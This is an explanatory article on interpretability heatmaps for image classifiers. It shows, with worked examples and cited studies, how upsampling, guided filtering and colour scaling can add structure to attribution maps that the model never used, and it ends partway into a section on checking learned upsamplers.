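# When interpretability tools add structure the model never used

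## What is a heatmap supposed to show about a model?

An attribution heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, is a coloured picture that marks which parts of a model's input contributed to its output. It is usually laid over the input, with warm colours for large contributions and cool colours for small ones. Heatmaps are a tool of interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. People use them to catch faults they can't see from an accuracy figure, such as a classifier recognising cars by the road behind them.

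*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as a function that takes a model and an input and returns one number for each part of the input. Those numbers usually go through several more steps before they become a heatmap, and some of those steps can add edges and shapes that did not come from the model. Finding them takes some knowledge of how an image classifier works.

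### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a number, the class score, for each category in its list. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier turns these numbers into scores through a stack of layers, each of which does a simple calculation on the output of the one before. Most classifiers in the heatmap literature are convolutional networks, in which a layer slides small grids of weights, learned in training, across its input. Each grid of weights produces a feature map, which is a grid of values that are high where some pattern is present and low elsewhere.

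Many layers move their weights in steps of more than one position, so the feature maps shrink as the picture passes through. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses ResNet-50 as its example, a widely used network whose last convolutional layer produces 2,048 feature maps of only 7 by 7 values. The network averages each map down to one number, and a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages gives the score for each class. The last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

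The gradient of a class score is the list of rates at which the score changes when each number feeding into it changes by a tiny amount. Software can compute all of these rates in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built a heatmap directly from them. Their starting point was a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For the pixel in row *i* and column *j*, with *S* the class score and *x* the picture, the map is

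$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij,\text{colour}}} \right|$$

In a gradient map, a high value marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot. This measures the score's sensitivity to the pixel, which is not quite the same as the pixel's contribution to the score. Sarpong and Commey give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient map would mark x as nearly irrelevant even though it produced the whole increase. In deep networks, gradients also tend to behave like noise, which is one reason to start from a later layer instead.

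Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, took that route with the class activation map (CAM). It is the sum of the last layer's feature maps, each multiplied by the weight that connects it to the class. CAM needs a network like ResNet-50, with nothing but averaging and a weighted sum after the last feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the restriction by taking the weights from gradients. With F^k for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of positions in it, the weight of that map is its average gradient:

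$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

and the Grad-CAM map is

$$L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k F^k_{ij} \right)$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −2, and values 3 and 1 at some position. The sum there is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the map shows 0.

### From 49 numbers to a coloured overlay

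Grad-CAM can compute a heatmap of ResNet-50's evidence for the class "dog" in a 224 by 224 photograph of a dog. The feature maps and gradients come from the model, but averaging the gradients over positions and applying a ReLU are choices of the method. The averaging is harmless in ResNet-50 because the gradient is the same at all 49 positions, but in networks with more layers after the feature maps it can put heat in the wrong place. The ReLU visibly affects the map in any network, because it makes a position with strong evidence against "dog" look the same as one with no influence. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only positive evidence, and they also found that the maps located objects less well without the ReLU. But a map that locates the dog well doesn't necessarily show where the network's evidence is.

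At this point, the heatmap is a coarse map of 49 cells. For ResNet-50, it follows from Zhou and colleagues' derivation that the cell values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor and a fixed offset. So we can calculate what fraction of the score each cell supplied.

Statements about pixels are different because each cell has a receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect it. In *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) calculated that the receptive fields in ResNet-50 are 483 pixels wide, although neighbouring cells are only 32 pixels apart. Heatmap software therefore draws each cell over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, one forty-ninth of the photograph, but the cell's value can depend on every pixel of the photograph. This is true even of the corner cells, according to the paper's position formulas.

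In practice the mismatch is smaller than you would expect from those numbers. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell shape, and that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. Drawing a cell over its block is therefore a reasonable guess, but still a guess. A classifier's training rewards only the total, whereas training a network to label each pixel, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, pushes each cell to describe its own neighbourhood.

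Upsampling then turns the 49 values into 50,176, one per pixel. Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which makes each new pixel a distance-weighted average of the nearest cells and produces soft blobs. Copying the nearest cell instead would give 49 flat squares from the same model output. Mucsányi and colleagues call this step "not theoretically justified", but grant that the enlarged maps do fairly well in tests.

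Some pipelines then use the photograph to refine the map. In an early example, Simonyan and colleagues wanted to locate the object in a picture. A gradient map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour to extend it to the rest. They took the pixels with the top 5 per cent of gradient values as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background's. The GraphCut segmentation algorithm then divided the whole photograph by colour. This is a sensible way to locate a dog, but it would be misleading as an account of the classifier, because it implies that the model used the dog's whole body when it may have used only the head.

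Last comes the colouring. *CHiQPM* (2025), a paper on a classifier with built-in explanations, writes out what typical software does. It divides the map by its own maximum, converts the result to colours, and blends the colours with the photograph:

$$\text{overlay} = \beta \cdot \text{colour}\left(\frac{\text{map}}{\max(\text{map})}\right) + (1-\beta) \cdot \text{photograph}$$

with β setting the balance. After the division a map that peaks at 0.02 and a map that peaks at 20 have the same red centre. *CHiQPM*'s own maps avoid this by fading the colours when a feature is less active than it typically is on training pictures that contain it. The limits of the colour scale matter too. Lowering the value at which the scale tops out spreads more colours over a narrower range of values, as *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) notes, so the hot region can grow without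 any change in the model. And because the photograph is part of the blend, the dog's outline is in the overlay whatever the map contains. A viewer can easily attach a shapeless blob to it.

### Added structure

The whole procedure fits in one expression:

**A = U(a(f, x), x)**

Here f is the model, x the input, a the attribution method, and U the refinement, which covers every step between the raw attribution and the displayed map A. The input appears twice. One copy goes through the model, and the attribution method works on the result. The other copy, called the guide, goes to U without passing through the model. GraphCut depends heavily on the guide, while plain bilinear enlargement ignores it.

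Added structure is then whatever in A persists when f changes, or moves when only the copy of x given to U changes.

The cleaner of these experiments changes the guide. We keep a(f, x) as it was for the dog but give U a photograph of a bicycle. If the edges of the heat now follow the bicycle's frame, they came from the guide, because the model never received a bicycle. The comparison has to use the heat layer before blending, since the blended image would show a bicycle anyway. This experiment cannot detect structure that enters through a. Some attribution formulas multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so the picture can show up in the map before U is applied.

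Changing the model covers that case. If another network replaces f while the photograph stays the same, any edge that remains in the heatmap is suspect. The most drastic replacement is a network with random weights, which is the basis of the randomisation tests. A mild replacement proves little, since two nearly identical networks should have nearly identical maps.

This is a working test rather than a perfect definition, mainly because models use edges too. Two well-trained classifiers may both rely on the outline of a dog's ears. Their maps would then correctly show the same outline, but the test would flag it as added. Added structure can also be correct without being evidence about the model. Suppose the ears did drive the score, but the 7 by 7 map was too coarse to hold their shape and the guide restored it. The displayed outline would be correct, but the guide would have supplied it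 even if the ears had not mattered. "Added" therefore refers only to where the structure came from, and added structure may still match what the model used.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be faithful, plausible or both. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility for how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can persuade people whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's answer was correct.

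Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate how a heatmap can be plausible but wrong with an invented text classifier. Its heatmap is rigged to highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because a sensible-looking heatmap signals a correct answer, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the classifier's decisions. The example is artificial, but it shows why neither users' approval nor their improved performance can establish that a heatmap is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about cases like that of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with its explanation and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning.

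Real maps are seldom so clear-cut. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10^−20. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they took as a sign of robustness. The map may well accurately show what supports the boxer score, but it doesn't explain the airliner decision, and someone who saw only the overlay couldn't tell that the network had misclassified the photograph.

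The same paper includes a map that looks odd but is probably faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The heatmap highlighted faces and hair rather than stethoscopes or uniforms. The network also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When the researchers added more male nurses and female doctors while keeping the training set the same size, accuracy on test pictures rose from 82 to 90 per cent. This improvement alone is weak support for the map, because balanced data could help a classifier whichever regions it relied on. The pattern of errors is better support, because it suggests, independently of the heatmap, that the network was using gender.

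Grad-CAM's faithfulness is a matter of degree. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with occlusion, which covers patches of the picture one at a time and records how much the score changes. Across 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for plain CAM, where 1 would mean that the two methods ordered the patches identically. Occlusion is an imperfect reference because a picture with a patch missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a low correlation does not by itself show that Grad-CAM is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful on every input, and they would rather researchers measured how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

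## How much detail can an enlarged heatmap hold?

*CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) points out that enlargement generates 99.9 per cent of the values in an enlarged Grad-CAM heatmap for ResNet-50.

The simplest enlargement methods compute the enlarged heatmap's values from the original cells alone, without using the photograph. Guided upsampling also uses the photograph. According to *AnchorUp* (2026), a paper on enlarging feature maps, guided methods mostly add edges and fine detail to what plain interpolation produces. Without a guide, enlargement can't add a dog's outline to the map, but it still produces shapes of its own.

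### One hot cell

A row of three cells, each 32 pixels wide, might have the values 0, 1 and 0. Nearest-neighbour upsampling gives every pixel the value of the closest cell, so the 1 becomes a box 32 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation puts each value at the centre of its cell and, along a single row, draws straight lines between the centres. The heat rises from 0 at the left centre to 1 at the middle one and falls back to 0 at the right one, forming a triangle 64 pixels wide at its base.

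If the software colours only pixels above a fraction *t* of the maximum, the coloured region is 32 pixels wide for the box at any threshold, but 64(1 − *t*) pixels wide for the triangle. The triangle's region is therefore 51 pixels wide at a threshold of 0.2, 32 at 0.5 and 13 at 0.8, although the three numbers from the network are the same each time. A collar 5 pixels wide or a patch of fur 30 pixels wide could have produced those numbers, and the width of the coloured region doesn't help to tell which did.

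In two dimensions, bilinear interpolation multiplies two such triangles, one for each direction, so the contours around a lone hot cell are close to diamonds near the peak. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) traces rhombus and cross patterns in Grad-CAM maps to bilinear upsampling. Every network with the same grid would get the same diamond around a lone hot cell, so the interpolation adds this structure without any guide.

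*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) enlarged a 7 by 7 map from ResNet-50 to 224 by 224 pixels using both nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour keeps the grid visible, which the paper calls "arguably more faithful to the underlying convolutional architecture", while bilinear maps are easier to read. The paper warns that the choice can bias people's impression of how precise a map is. Most Grad-CAM software uses bilinear by default.

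Their measurements on six networks suggest that the choice between bilinear and blocky maps matters little for scores. For ordinary Grad-CAM on correctly classified photographs, bilinear maps overlapped the object's true outline slightly better than blocky ones on all six networks, by 0.005 to 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, probably because objects are rounder than grid squares. To test how well the maps fit the network rather than the object, they also restored the pixels of a blurred photograph in order of heat and recorded how quickly the network's confidence recovered. The blocky maps did better on four of the six networks.

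I would not read too much into "more faithful" here, but the blocks have the practical advantage that a viewer can see there are only 49 of them. Their edges are just grid lines and don't show where the evidence stops.

### The pixels behind a cell

A cell's value can depend on pixels far outside its block because each layer widens the region that contributes to it. A 3 by 3 grid of weights takes input from one position and its immediate neighbours, which already depend on their own neighbours. After two such layers, the region is 5 pixels across, and after three it is 7. After a layer that moves its weights in steps of two, neighbouring positions lie two pixels apart, so each further 3 by 3 layer widens the region by four pixels instead of two.

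*Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives an example in which the region behind each cell is known exactly. The network has no padding, the border of extra values that most networks put around their feature maps. Its receptive fields are 200 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, so a picture 224 pixels wide gives (224 − 200)/8 + 1 = 4 cells per side. Each cell describes a square that covers about 80 per cent of the picture, but ordinary heatmap software would draw it over a block covering 6 per cent.

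Luo and colleagues showed that those pixels do not all matter equally. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tested which ones drive a given cell by altering a photograph in 500 small steps, each chosen to push that cell's values towards zero, and mapping the pixels that changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells of ResNet-101 depended on the head or an ear, and others on much of the body and the background. In two deep face-recognition networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. In a shallower network, the pixels that mattered were closer to the expected blocks. These results come from a few example pictures, and the pixels that most easily push a cell's values towards zero need not be the ones that normally produce those values. Still, the results cast doubt on the assumption that a deep network's cells describe the blocks beneath them.

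Kim and colleagues had proposed to draw each cell over the area that influences it. They measured the average influence of each pixel on the last feature map of VGG-16 and fitted a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve, to the result. The fit was close, with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels horizontally and 33 vertically. Gaussian upsampling then spreads every cell's value over the picture in that shape and adds up the contributions. For a pixel at (*p*, *q*), with *L*ᵢⱼ the value of a cell centred at (*p*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ), the heat is

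$$H(p,q) = \sum_{i,j} L_{ij} \exp\left[-\frac{(p-p_i)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{(q-q_j)^2}{2\sigma_q^2}\right]$$

A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 32 pixels would turn the lone hot cell from the earlier example into a bump 75 pixels wide at half its height, compared with 32 pixels for both the box and the triangle. In VGG-16 the cells are only 16 pixels apart, so the Gaussians overlap heavily and the enlarged map is blurrier than the original grid. Kim and colleagues accept this because they want to link cells to pixels, not to increase resolution.

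The blur more accurately shows what we can learn from a cell, but one Gaussian for all cells is an average and can't represent the shifted and unequal regions that Zhang and Günther found. Test results are also mixed. Kim and colleagues masked the half of each picture with the least heat and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Replacing bilinear with Gaussian upsampling reduced the average fall from 47.9 to 43.6 per cent for Grad-CAM, but increased it from 45.6 to 47.8 per cent for Grad-CAM++, a variant with different weights. They attribute this to smoothing twice, because both methods already smooth the map when they average gradients. If the score depends on getting the amount of blur right, it is weak evidence that the Gaussian marks the right pixels.

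### Counting the cells under a target

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, propose a simple limit on detail. If a target fills a fraction ρ of the image and the coarse map has *N* cells, the target occupies about

$$n = \rho N$$

cells. An object that fills a tenth of a photograph occupies 4.9 cells of a 7 by 7 map. When *n* is near 1 or below, the map may have only a single value for the whole target, and no choice of weights can show where the target lies within a cell.

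Their main example is a brain-scan classifier with 97.9 per cent accuracy and a final grid of 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours fill 1.41 per cent of the image on average, or 0.90 of the grid's 64 cells. The researchers scored the heatmaps with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the hottest pixel lies inside the tumour's outline. Grad-CAM scored 1.3 per cent on these tumours, about what a randomly chosen pixel would score.

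The grid alone can't account for most of this failure, though Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues present it as a consequence of the grid. A bilinear map peaks at the centre of a cell, and a compact patch of 0.9 cells placed at random would cover a centre almost nine times in ten. Pituitary tumours may lie between centres more often than a random patch would, because the gland has a fixed place in the head. But other methods did better on the same grid. The researchers' own weighting scored 7.3 per cent, and LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, scored 12.3 per cent.

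Cell counts also don't predict the scores for two other tumour types. Gliomas occupy 2.47 cells on average and meningiomas 2.98, yet Grad-CAM scored 9.4 per cent on gliomas and 46.9 per cent on meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue. If so, a faithful map would peak outside the tumour outline and be scored as a miss. They describe the cell count as an upper bound on precision, which is safer than using it to predict scores.

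### Adding finer layers

One way to add detail is to combine the last layer's map with maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids. But early layers respond to edges and textures regardless of the class. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) found that maps from early layers alone highlighted things all over the picture.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues scale a 30 by 30 map and the 8 by 8 map to the same range, enlarge both with bilinear interpolation and average them. A pituitary tumour occupies 12.7 cells of the finer grid, and their method's score on these tumours rose from 7.3 to 27.7 per cent. Across all tumours, the effect of adding the finer layer depended on the weighting. It raised the score from 25.8 to 43.3 per cent when the weights could vary by position, but lowered it from 20.5 to 18.7 per cent for a method with a single weight per feature map, as in Grad-CAM.

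The benefit also depends on the size of the target. On everyday photographs with a 7 by 7 final grid, the finer layer increased both the share of heat inside the object's box and the overlap with the box when objects were small, but reduced both when objects were large. The effect switched from gain to loss at an object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. The finer layer never lowered the pointing-game score, but its gain shrank from 21 percentage points for objects covering less than 5 per cent of the image to 1 point for those covering more than 35 per cent.

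Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had predicted a threshold of four cells, reasoning that a target must span two cells in each direction to be sure of containing a cell centre. One cell in each direction is enough, so the argument doesn't really lead to four. The threshold is better treated as a measurement on one set of photographs and one network.

Wall and colleagues combine Grad-CAM maps from every convolutional layer. They enlarge the maps to a common size and weight each by its layer's average gradient, with a cap that stops a few layers from dominating. The user sets this cap as a percentile. On the network DenseNet-121, overlap with the object's outline rose from 0.390 for ordinary Grad-CAM to 0.468 when the best setting was chosen for each picture by comparison with the true outline. The best single setting for all pictures gave 0.445. Someone who adjusts the setting by eye is likely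 to stop at the map that looks right, whether or not it is faithful.

Englebert and colleagues use the early layers more cautiously. They divide each value of an early layer's finer map by the average of its neighbourhood, then multiply the result by the enlarged coarse map. The coarse map thus roughly determines how much heat each neighbourhood gets, and the finer map determines how that heat is distributed within it. This keeps the heat near the regions highlighted in the last layer. But if an early layer responds strongly to a dog's outline, the heat will gather along the outline even when the evidence for "dog" came from the fur inside it.

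### Interpolating only the model's own signals

Jalwana and colleagues get finer maps from the last layer itself. Their method, CAMERAS, enlarges the photograph in steps from 224 to about 1,000 pixels per side and runs the network on each version. Larger inputs produce larger final feature maps, from 7 cells per side at the original size to roughly 31 at the largest. CAMERAS discards any version that changes the predicted class, resizes the remaining feature maps and gradients to 224 by 224, and averages each set across the versions. It then multiplies the averaged gradients and feature maps position by position to make the heatmap.

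The CAMERAS paper argues that sharpening a map with outside information makes it fail sanity checks such as the randomisation tests. It conjectures that CAMERAS maps will always pass these checks as long as the interpolation is a simple, first-order function of signals that originate in the model. CAMERAS therefore uses bilinear interpolation, and the paper shows an example in which a ResNet's map breaks up as the network's layers are randomised.

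The conjecture is right that an enlargement step can't copy edges from a photograph it never receives. But the map may still not depend on what the model has learned, because a model's internal signals can also carry the picture's edges. Eigen-CAM, for example, builds its map entirely from a layer's activations, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that the map did not change when they randomised the classifier's final layer. CAMERAS is less exposed to this problem because it also uses gradients of the class score, not because of its interpolation.

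The conjecture also doesn't cover accuracy. Jalwana and colleagues argue separately that larger inputs bring the maps closer to an ideal full-resolution map, because interpolation has smaller gaps to fill. This assumes that the maps from all the input sizes are samples of one underlying map. But a network may well respond to different features when a dog's ear is four times as large, even if it still classifies the image as "dog". The extra detail in a CAMERAS map does come from the model, but much of it comes from the model's response to enlarged photographs, while the map is supposed to explain a decision the model made on the original.

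## How do the picture's edges get into a refined heatmap?

Most methods that sharpen a map use the photograph, because the coarse map doesn't contain the detail they add. *AnchorUp* states that for feature maps, the extra detail "has to come from the image". CAMERAS is an exception, as it enlarges its maps without using the photograph.

These methods assume that the map should change where the photograph changes. This is often reasonable. If a classifier relied on a dog's head, its evidence probably stopped near the edge of the head. But the methods apply the assumption to every edge in the photograph, including edges that the classifier ignored. The sharpened map looks equally precise whether or not the classifier used the edges it follows.

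### Averaging by colour

The basic method is joint bilateral upsampling, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2007. It makes each pixel of the enlarged map a weighted average of nearby cells. In a rearranged form of the formula that Seo, Hamilton and Kim (2025) give in *Upsample Anything*, the heat at pixel *p* is

$$H(p) = \frac{\sum_q w(p,q)\,L(q)}{\sum_q w(p,q)}, \qquad w(p,q) = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma_s^2)} \times e^{-c^2/(2\sigma_r^2)}$$

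Here *L*(*q*) is the value of cell *q*, *w*(*p*,*q*) is its weight, *d* is the distance from the pixel to the cell's centre, and *c* is the difference between their colours in the guide. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes them add up to 1. The first exponential gives more weight to cells near the pixel, and the second to cells with a similar colour in the guide. The constants σₛ and σᵣ set how quickly the weight drops with distance and with colour difference.

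Suppose two cells in the same row have the values 0.2 and 0.8, and their centres are 5 pixels apart. The guide is black (0) at the left centre and white (1) at the right one, with one sharp edge in between. Let σₛ be 2.5 pixels and σᵣ be 0.25.

The second pixel is 2 pixels from the left centre and 3 from the right one, which gives distance weights of 0.73 and 0.49. If the guide's edge comes after the first pixel, the second pixel is white. Its colour weight is 1 for the right cell and e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003, for the left cell. The combined weights are 0.0002 for the left cell and 0.49 for the right, so the pixel's heat is 0.80. If the guide's edge comes after the third pixel instead, the second pixel is black, so the colour weights swap and its heat is 0.20.

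| Guide | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One colour throughout | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Edge after pixel 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Edge after pixel 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The coarse map is the same in every row, so the position of the step comes entirely from the guide. A larger σᵣ weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With σᵣ = 1 and the edge after pixel 1, the four values are 0.29, 0.51, 0.63 and 0.71, and the largest jump is still at the guide's edge.

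This method can't make a pixel hotter than the hottest cell in the average or cooler than the coolest, because the weights are never negative and always add up to 1. If both cells had the value 0.5, all four pixels would get 0.5 with any guide. Seo and colleagues therefore describe such methods as reweighting existing values without generating content.

That is true of the values but not of their positions. The limit also helps least around hot spots, where people look most closely, because the cells there are unequal by definition. It weakens as the average takes in more cells, and a common window of 5 by 5 would cover 25 of the 49 cells in a ResNet-50 heatmap. Distant cells normally get very little weight, but if no nearby cell matches a pixel's colour, a matching cell further away can dominate the average.

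### Fitting a line in every window

The guided filter is another standard method, and its output can go outside the range of the coarse values. *From Tokens to Pixels* (Fromme, Markowski and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of enlarging feature maps and noted that only the guided filter could do this.

It starts from a map *h* that bilinear interpolation has already enlarged. In each small window, it finds the straight line that best predicts *h* from the guide's brightness *I*, and it uses the line's predictions as the new map:

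$$H = aI + b, \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(I,h)}{\mathrm{var}(I)+\varepsilon}, \qquad b = \bar{h} - a\bar{I}$$

The bars denote averages over the window, and ε is a small constant that keeps *a* from becoming too large. Because *a* and *b* are fixed within the window, the gradient of the output is

$$\nabla H = a \nabla I$$

So every edge in the guide appears in the heatmap, multiplied by *a*. The full method averages *a* and *b* over all the windows that contain a pixel, which makes the relation approximate, but the guide's edges still carry over into the heatmap.

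For example, half of a window might show grass with a brightness of 0.2 and a heat of 0.2, and the other half a dog's coat with a brightness of 0.6 and a heat of 0.8. If we ignore ε, the line has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −0.1. A dark whisker and a shiny spot on the coat are too small to affect the fit much. The whisker, with a brightness of 0.4, gets a heat of 0.5. The shiny spot, with a brightness of 0.9, gets 1.25, which is more than any value in the coarse map. The coarse map had the same heat over the whole coat, but the filter adds both details because heat rises with brightness in the rest of the window.

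The filter adds no edges when *a* is zero. This happens when the heat is constant across the window, a case in which joint bilateral upsampling also adds no edges, and when the heat varies but has no linear relation to brightness. A large ε pushes *a* towards zero but makes the map blurrier. If *a* is negative, bright details become cool spots. None of these cases depends on whether the network used the details.

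### Texture copying

Heatmaps have no full-resolution reference that would show which of these edges are wrong, but depth maps often do. A depth camera records the distance to each point in a scene, usually at low resolution. Consumer depth cameras capture about 200,000 pixels, compared with 40 million for a phone's colour camera (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, *Guided Depth Map Super-resolution*, 2023). Researchers therefore use a colour photograph of the same scene to guide the enlargement of the depth map, and can check the result against a more detailed scan or a computer-generated scene.

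Zhong and colleagues report that filtering methods tend to produce artefacts where depth edges and colour edges disagree. One such artefact is texture copying, in which patterns on a surface turn into false depth. For example, if a wall with a poster on it faces the camera directly, all the depth values are equal and joint bilateral upsampling leaves them unchanged. If the wall recedes, neighbouring depth readings might be 2.0 and 2.2 metres, and the filter can turn that gradual change into a 20-centimetre step at the poster's edge. The opposite error occurs when a dark chair stands in front of a dark wall. No colour edge marks the change in depth, so the boundary stays blurred.

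One response is to transfer only edges that appear in both pictures. Zhong and colleagues list several filters that do this, including one that updates its guidance from the depth map as it runs. This seems less promising for heatmaps, because a 7 by 7 map has so few edges that comparing it with the photograph would rarely show which of the photograph's edges to leave out.

Fromme and colleagues' experiments are closer to heatmaps, because they enlarged the features of a neural network, CARL. CARL processes hyperspectral images, which record many wavelength bands at each pixel instead of three colours. Each of its cells covered 50 by 50 camera pixels. They recorded a colour chart with 24 plain patches, measured the patches' outlines to within a pixel, and tested how well a simple classifier could find those outlines from the enlarged features.

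Within a narrow band around the outlines, the classifier's regions overlapped the true ones by 13 per cent with bilinear interpolation and by 67 per cent with joint bilateral upsampling, which used the hyperspectral image itself as its guide. When the researchers applied the same kind of classifier directly to the image's raw spectra, without CARL, the overlap was 63 per cent, so the guide already contained edges about as precise as those in the enlarged features. CARL's features helped to identify the patches, but the precise position of the borders came from the guide.

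A second comparison supports this. Four of the patches look almost as dark as the chart's frame in ordinary colour but differ from it at other wavelengths. On these patches, replacing an ordinary colour guide with the hyperspectral one, while keeping CARL's features the same, raised the overlap by up to 29 percentage points.

The chart is an easy test for guided methods, since every colour edge on it is also a material edge. The overlap kept rising as the researchers reduced σᵣ to the smallest value they tried. One pixel they analyse in detail shows how strong the colour term is at that setting. The pixel was just inside an orange patch, but its own cell lay mostly over the frame. I calculate from their numbers that the distance term gave the pixel's own cell about 1.8 times the weight of the neighbouring orange cell, while the colour term gave the orange cell more than 10⁵⁰ times the weight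 of the pixel's own. Colour therefore determined the result almost entirely, and in this case the result was correct.

On images of placenta and mouth tissue, the same narrow setting also copied texture, reflections and noise from the guide. Making σᵣ four times as large kept the strong boundaries but widened them. This part of the study judged a small number of images by eye, because the accuracy of the available tissue outlines was unknown. The result is still relevant to heatmaps, because a setting that gives excellent results where every edge is real can fail on pictures with reflections and fur.

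### Learning how to blend the cells

Newer methods use training to decide how to blend the cells. Most of them enlarge a network's feature maps and leave the heatmap for later. For a CAM, the order doesn't matter as long as the enlargement is a weighted average. With *w*ₖ for the class weight of feature map *k* and α(*p*,*q*) for the weight of cell *q* at pixel *p*,

$$\sum_k w_k \left( \sum_q \alpha(p,q)\, F^k(q) \right) = \sum_q \alpha(p,q) \left( \sum_k w_k F^k(q) \right)$$

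The left side is a CAM made from enlarged features, and the right side is an enlarged CAM, so the points above about moving borders apply to both.

*JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) gets the weights from attention, a standard operation in neural networks. It computes a list of numbers for each output pixel, called a query, and one for each cell, called a key. The better a query matches a key, the more that cell contributes to the pixel. The queries come from the photograph's colours and textures, while the keys combine the photograph with the network's features. The method then takes the weighted average of the cell values without altering them.

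In *AnyUp*, Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) also average unaltered features, but they restrict each pixel to cells in a window around it. They found that a pixel in JAFAR, which can draw on any cell in the picture, sometimes drew on distant and unrelated areas. In a heatmap, this could put heat from one object onto a distant one. They also changed the first layer to accept features from any network, so users don't have to train a new upsampler for each one.

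AnchorUp goes further in this direction. It combines a plain interpolation with a guided prediction:

$$F_{\text{out}} = F_{\text{plain}} + g\,(F_{\text{guided}} - F_{\text{plain}})$$

The guide's correction is the term in brackets multiplied by *g*, a single number learned in training. When the plain part was bilinear, *g* was 0.62. The correction was nearly flat inside objects, but it was stronger than the plain interpolation for patterns that repeat every 3 to 17 pixels. The network's own cells were 16 pixels wide.

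AnchorUp computes its blending weights from the photograph alone and uses the features of the network under study only as the values to be averaged. For a given photograph and grid size, it therefore blends the cells in the same proportions for every network, including one with random weights. AnchorUp was trained on a single network, DINOv3, and then applied unchanged to six others. This is convenient for tasks such as labelling the pixels of a street scene. But when a heatmap is meant to explain a different network, a rule learned from DINOv3 still determines where the edges go.

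Singh, Nihal and Hoskere (2027) argue in *PixelUp* that guides relying on colour and local texture produce textural artefacts and can merge different objects that look alike. PixelUp takes its guidance from a second pretrained network, a version of DINOv3 that has learned to recognise the contents of pictures. When Singh and colleagues removed this network, the score for labelling street scenes dropped from 68.2 to 62.9, and when they kept it but shuffled its learned weights, the score dropped to 56.1.

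Semantic guidance probably reduces texture copying, but it also makes added structure harder to notice. Copied fur or reflections look odd enough to raise suspicion, whereas a clean outline around the dog seems to show how the classifier works, even though the second network may have supplied it.

Refinement can also remove structure that belongs to the model. Some networks' features contain regular patterns that come from how the network encodes position. Couairon and colleagues count JAFAR's suppression of these patterns as an advantage. It is an advantage for labelling pixels, but someone studying the network may need to see the patterns.

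### Checking the added detail against the model

A serious defence of learned upsamplers is that most were trained to reproduce real outputs of the network, which ties at least some of the detail to the model.

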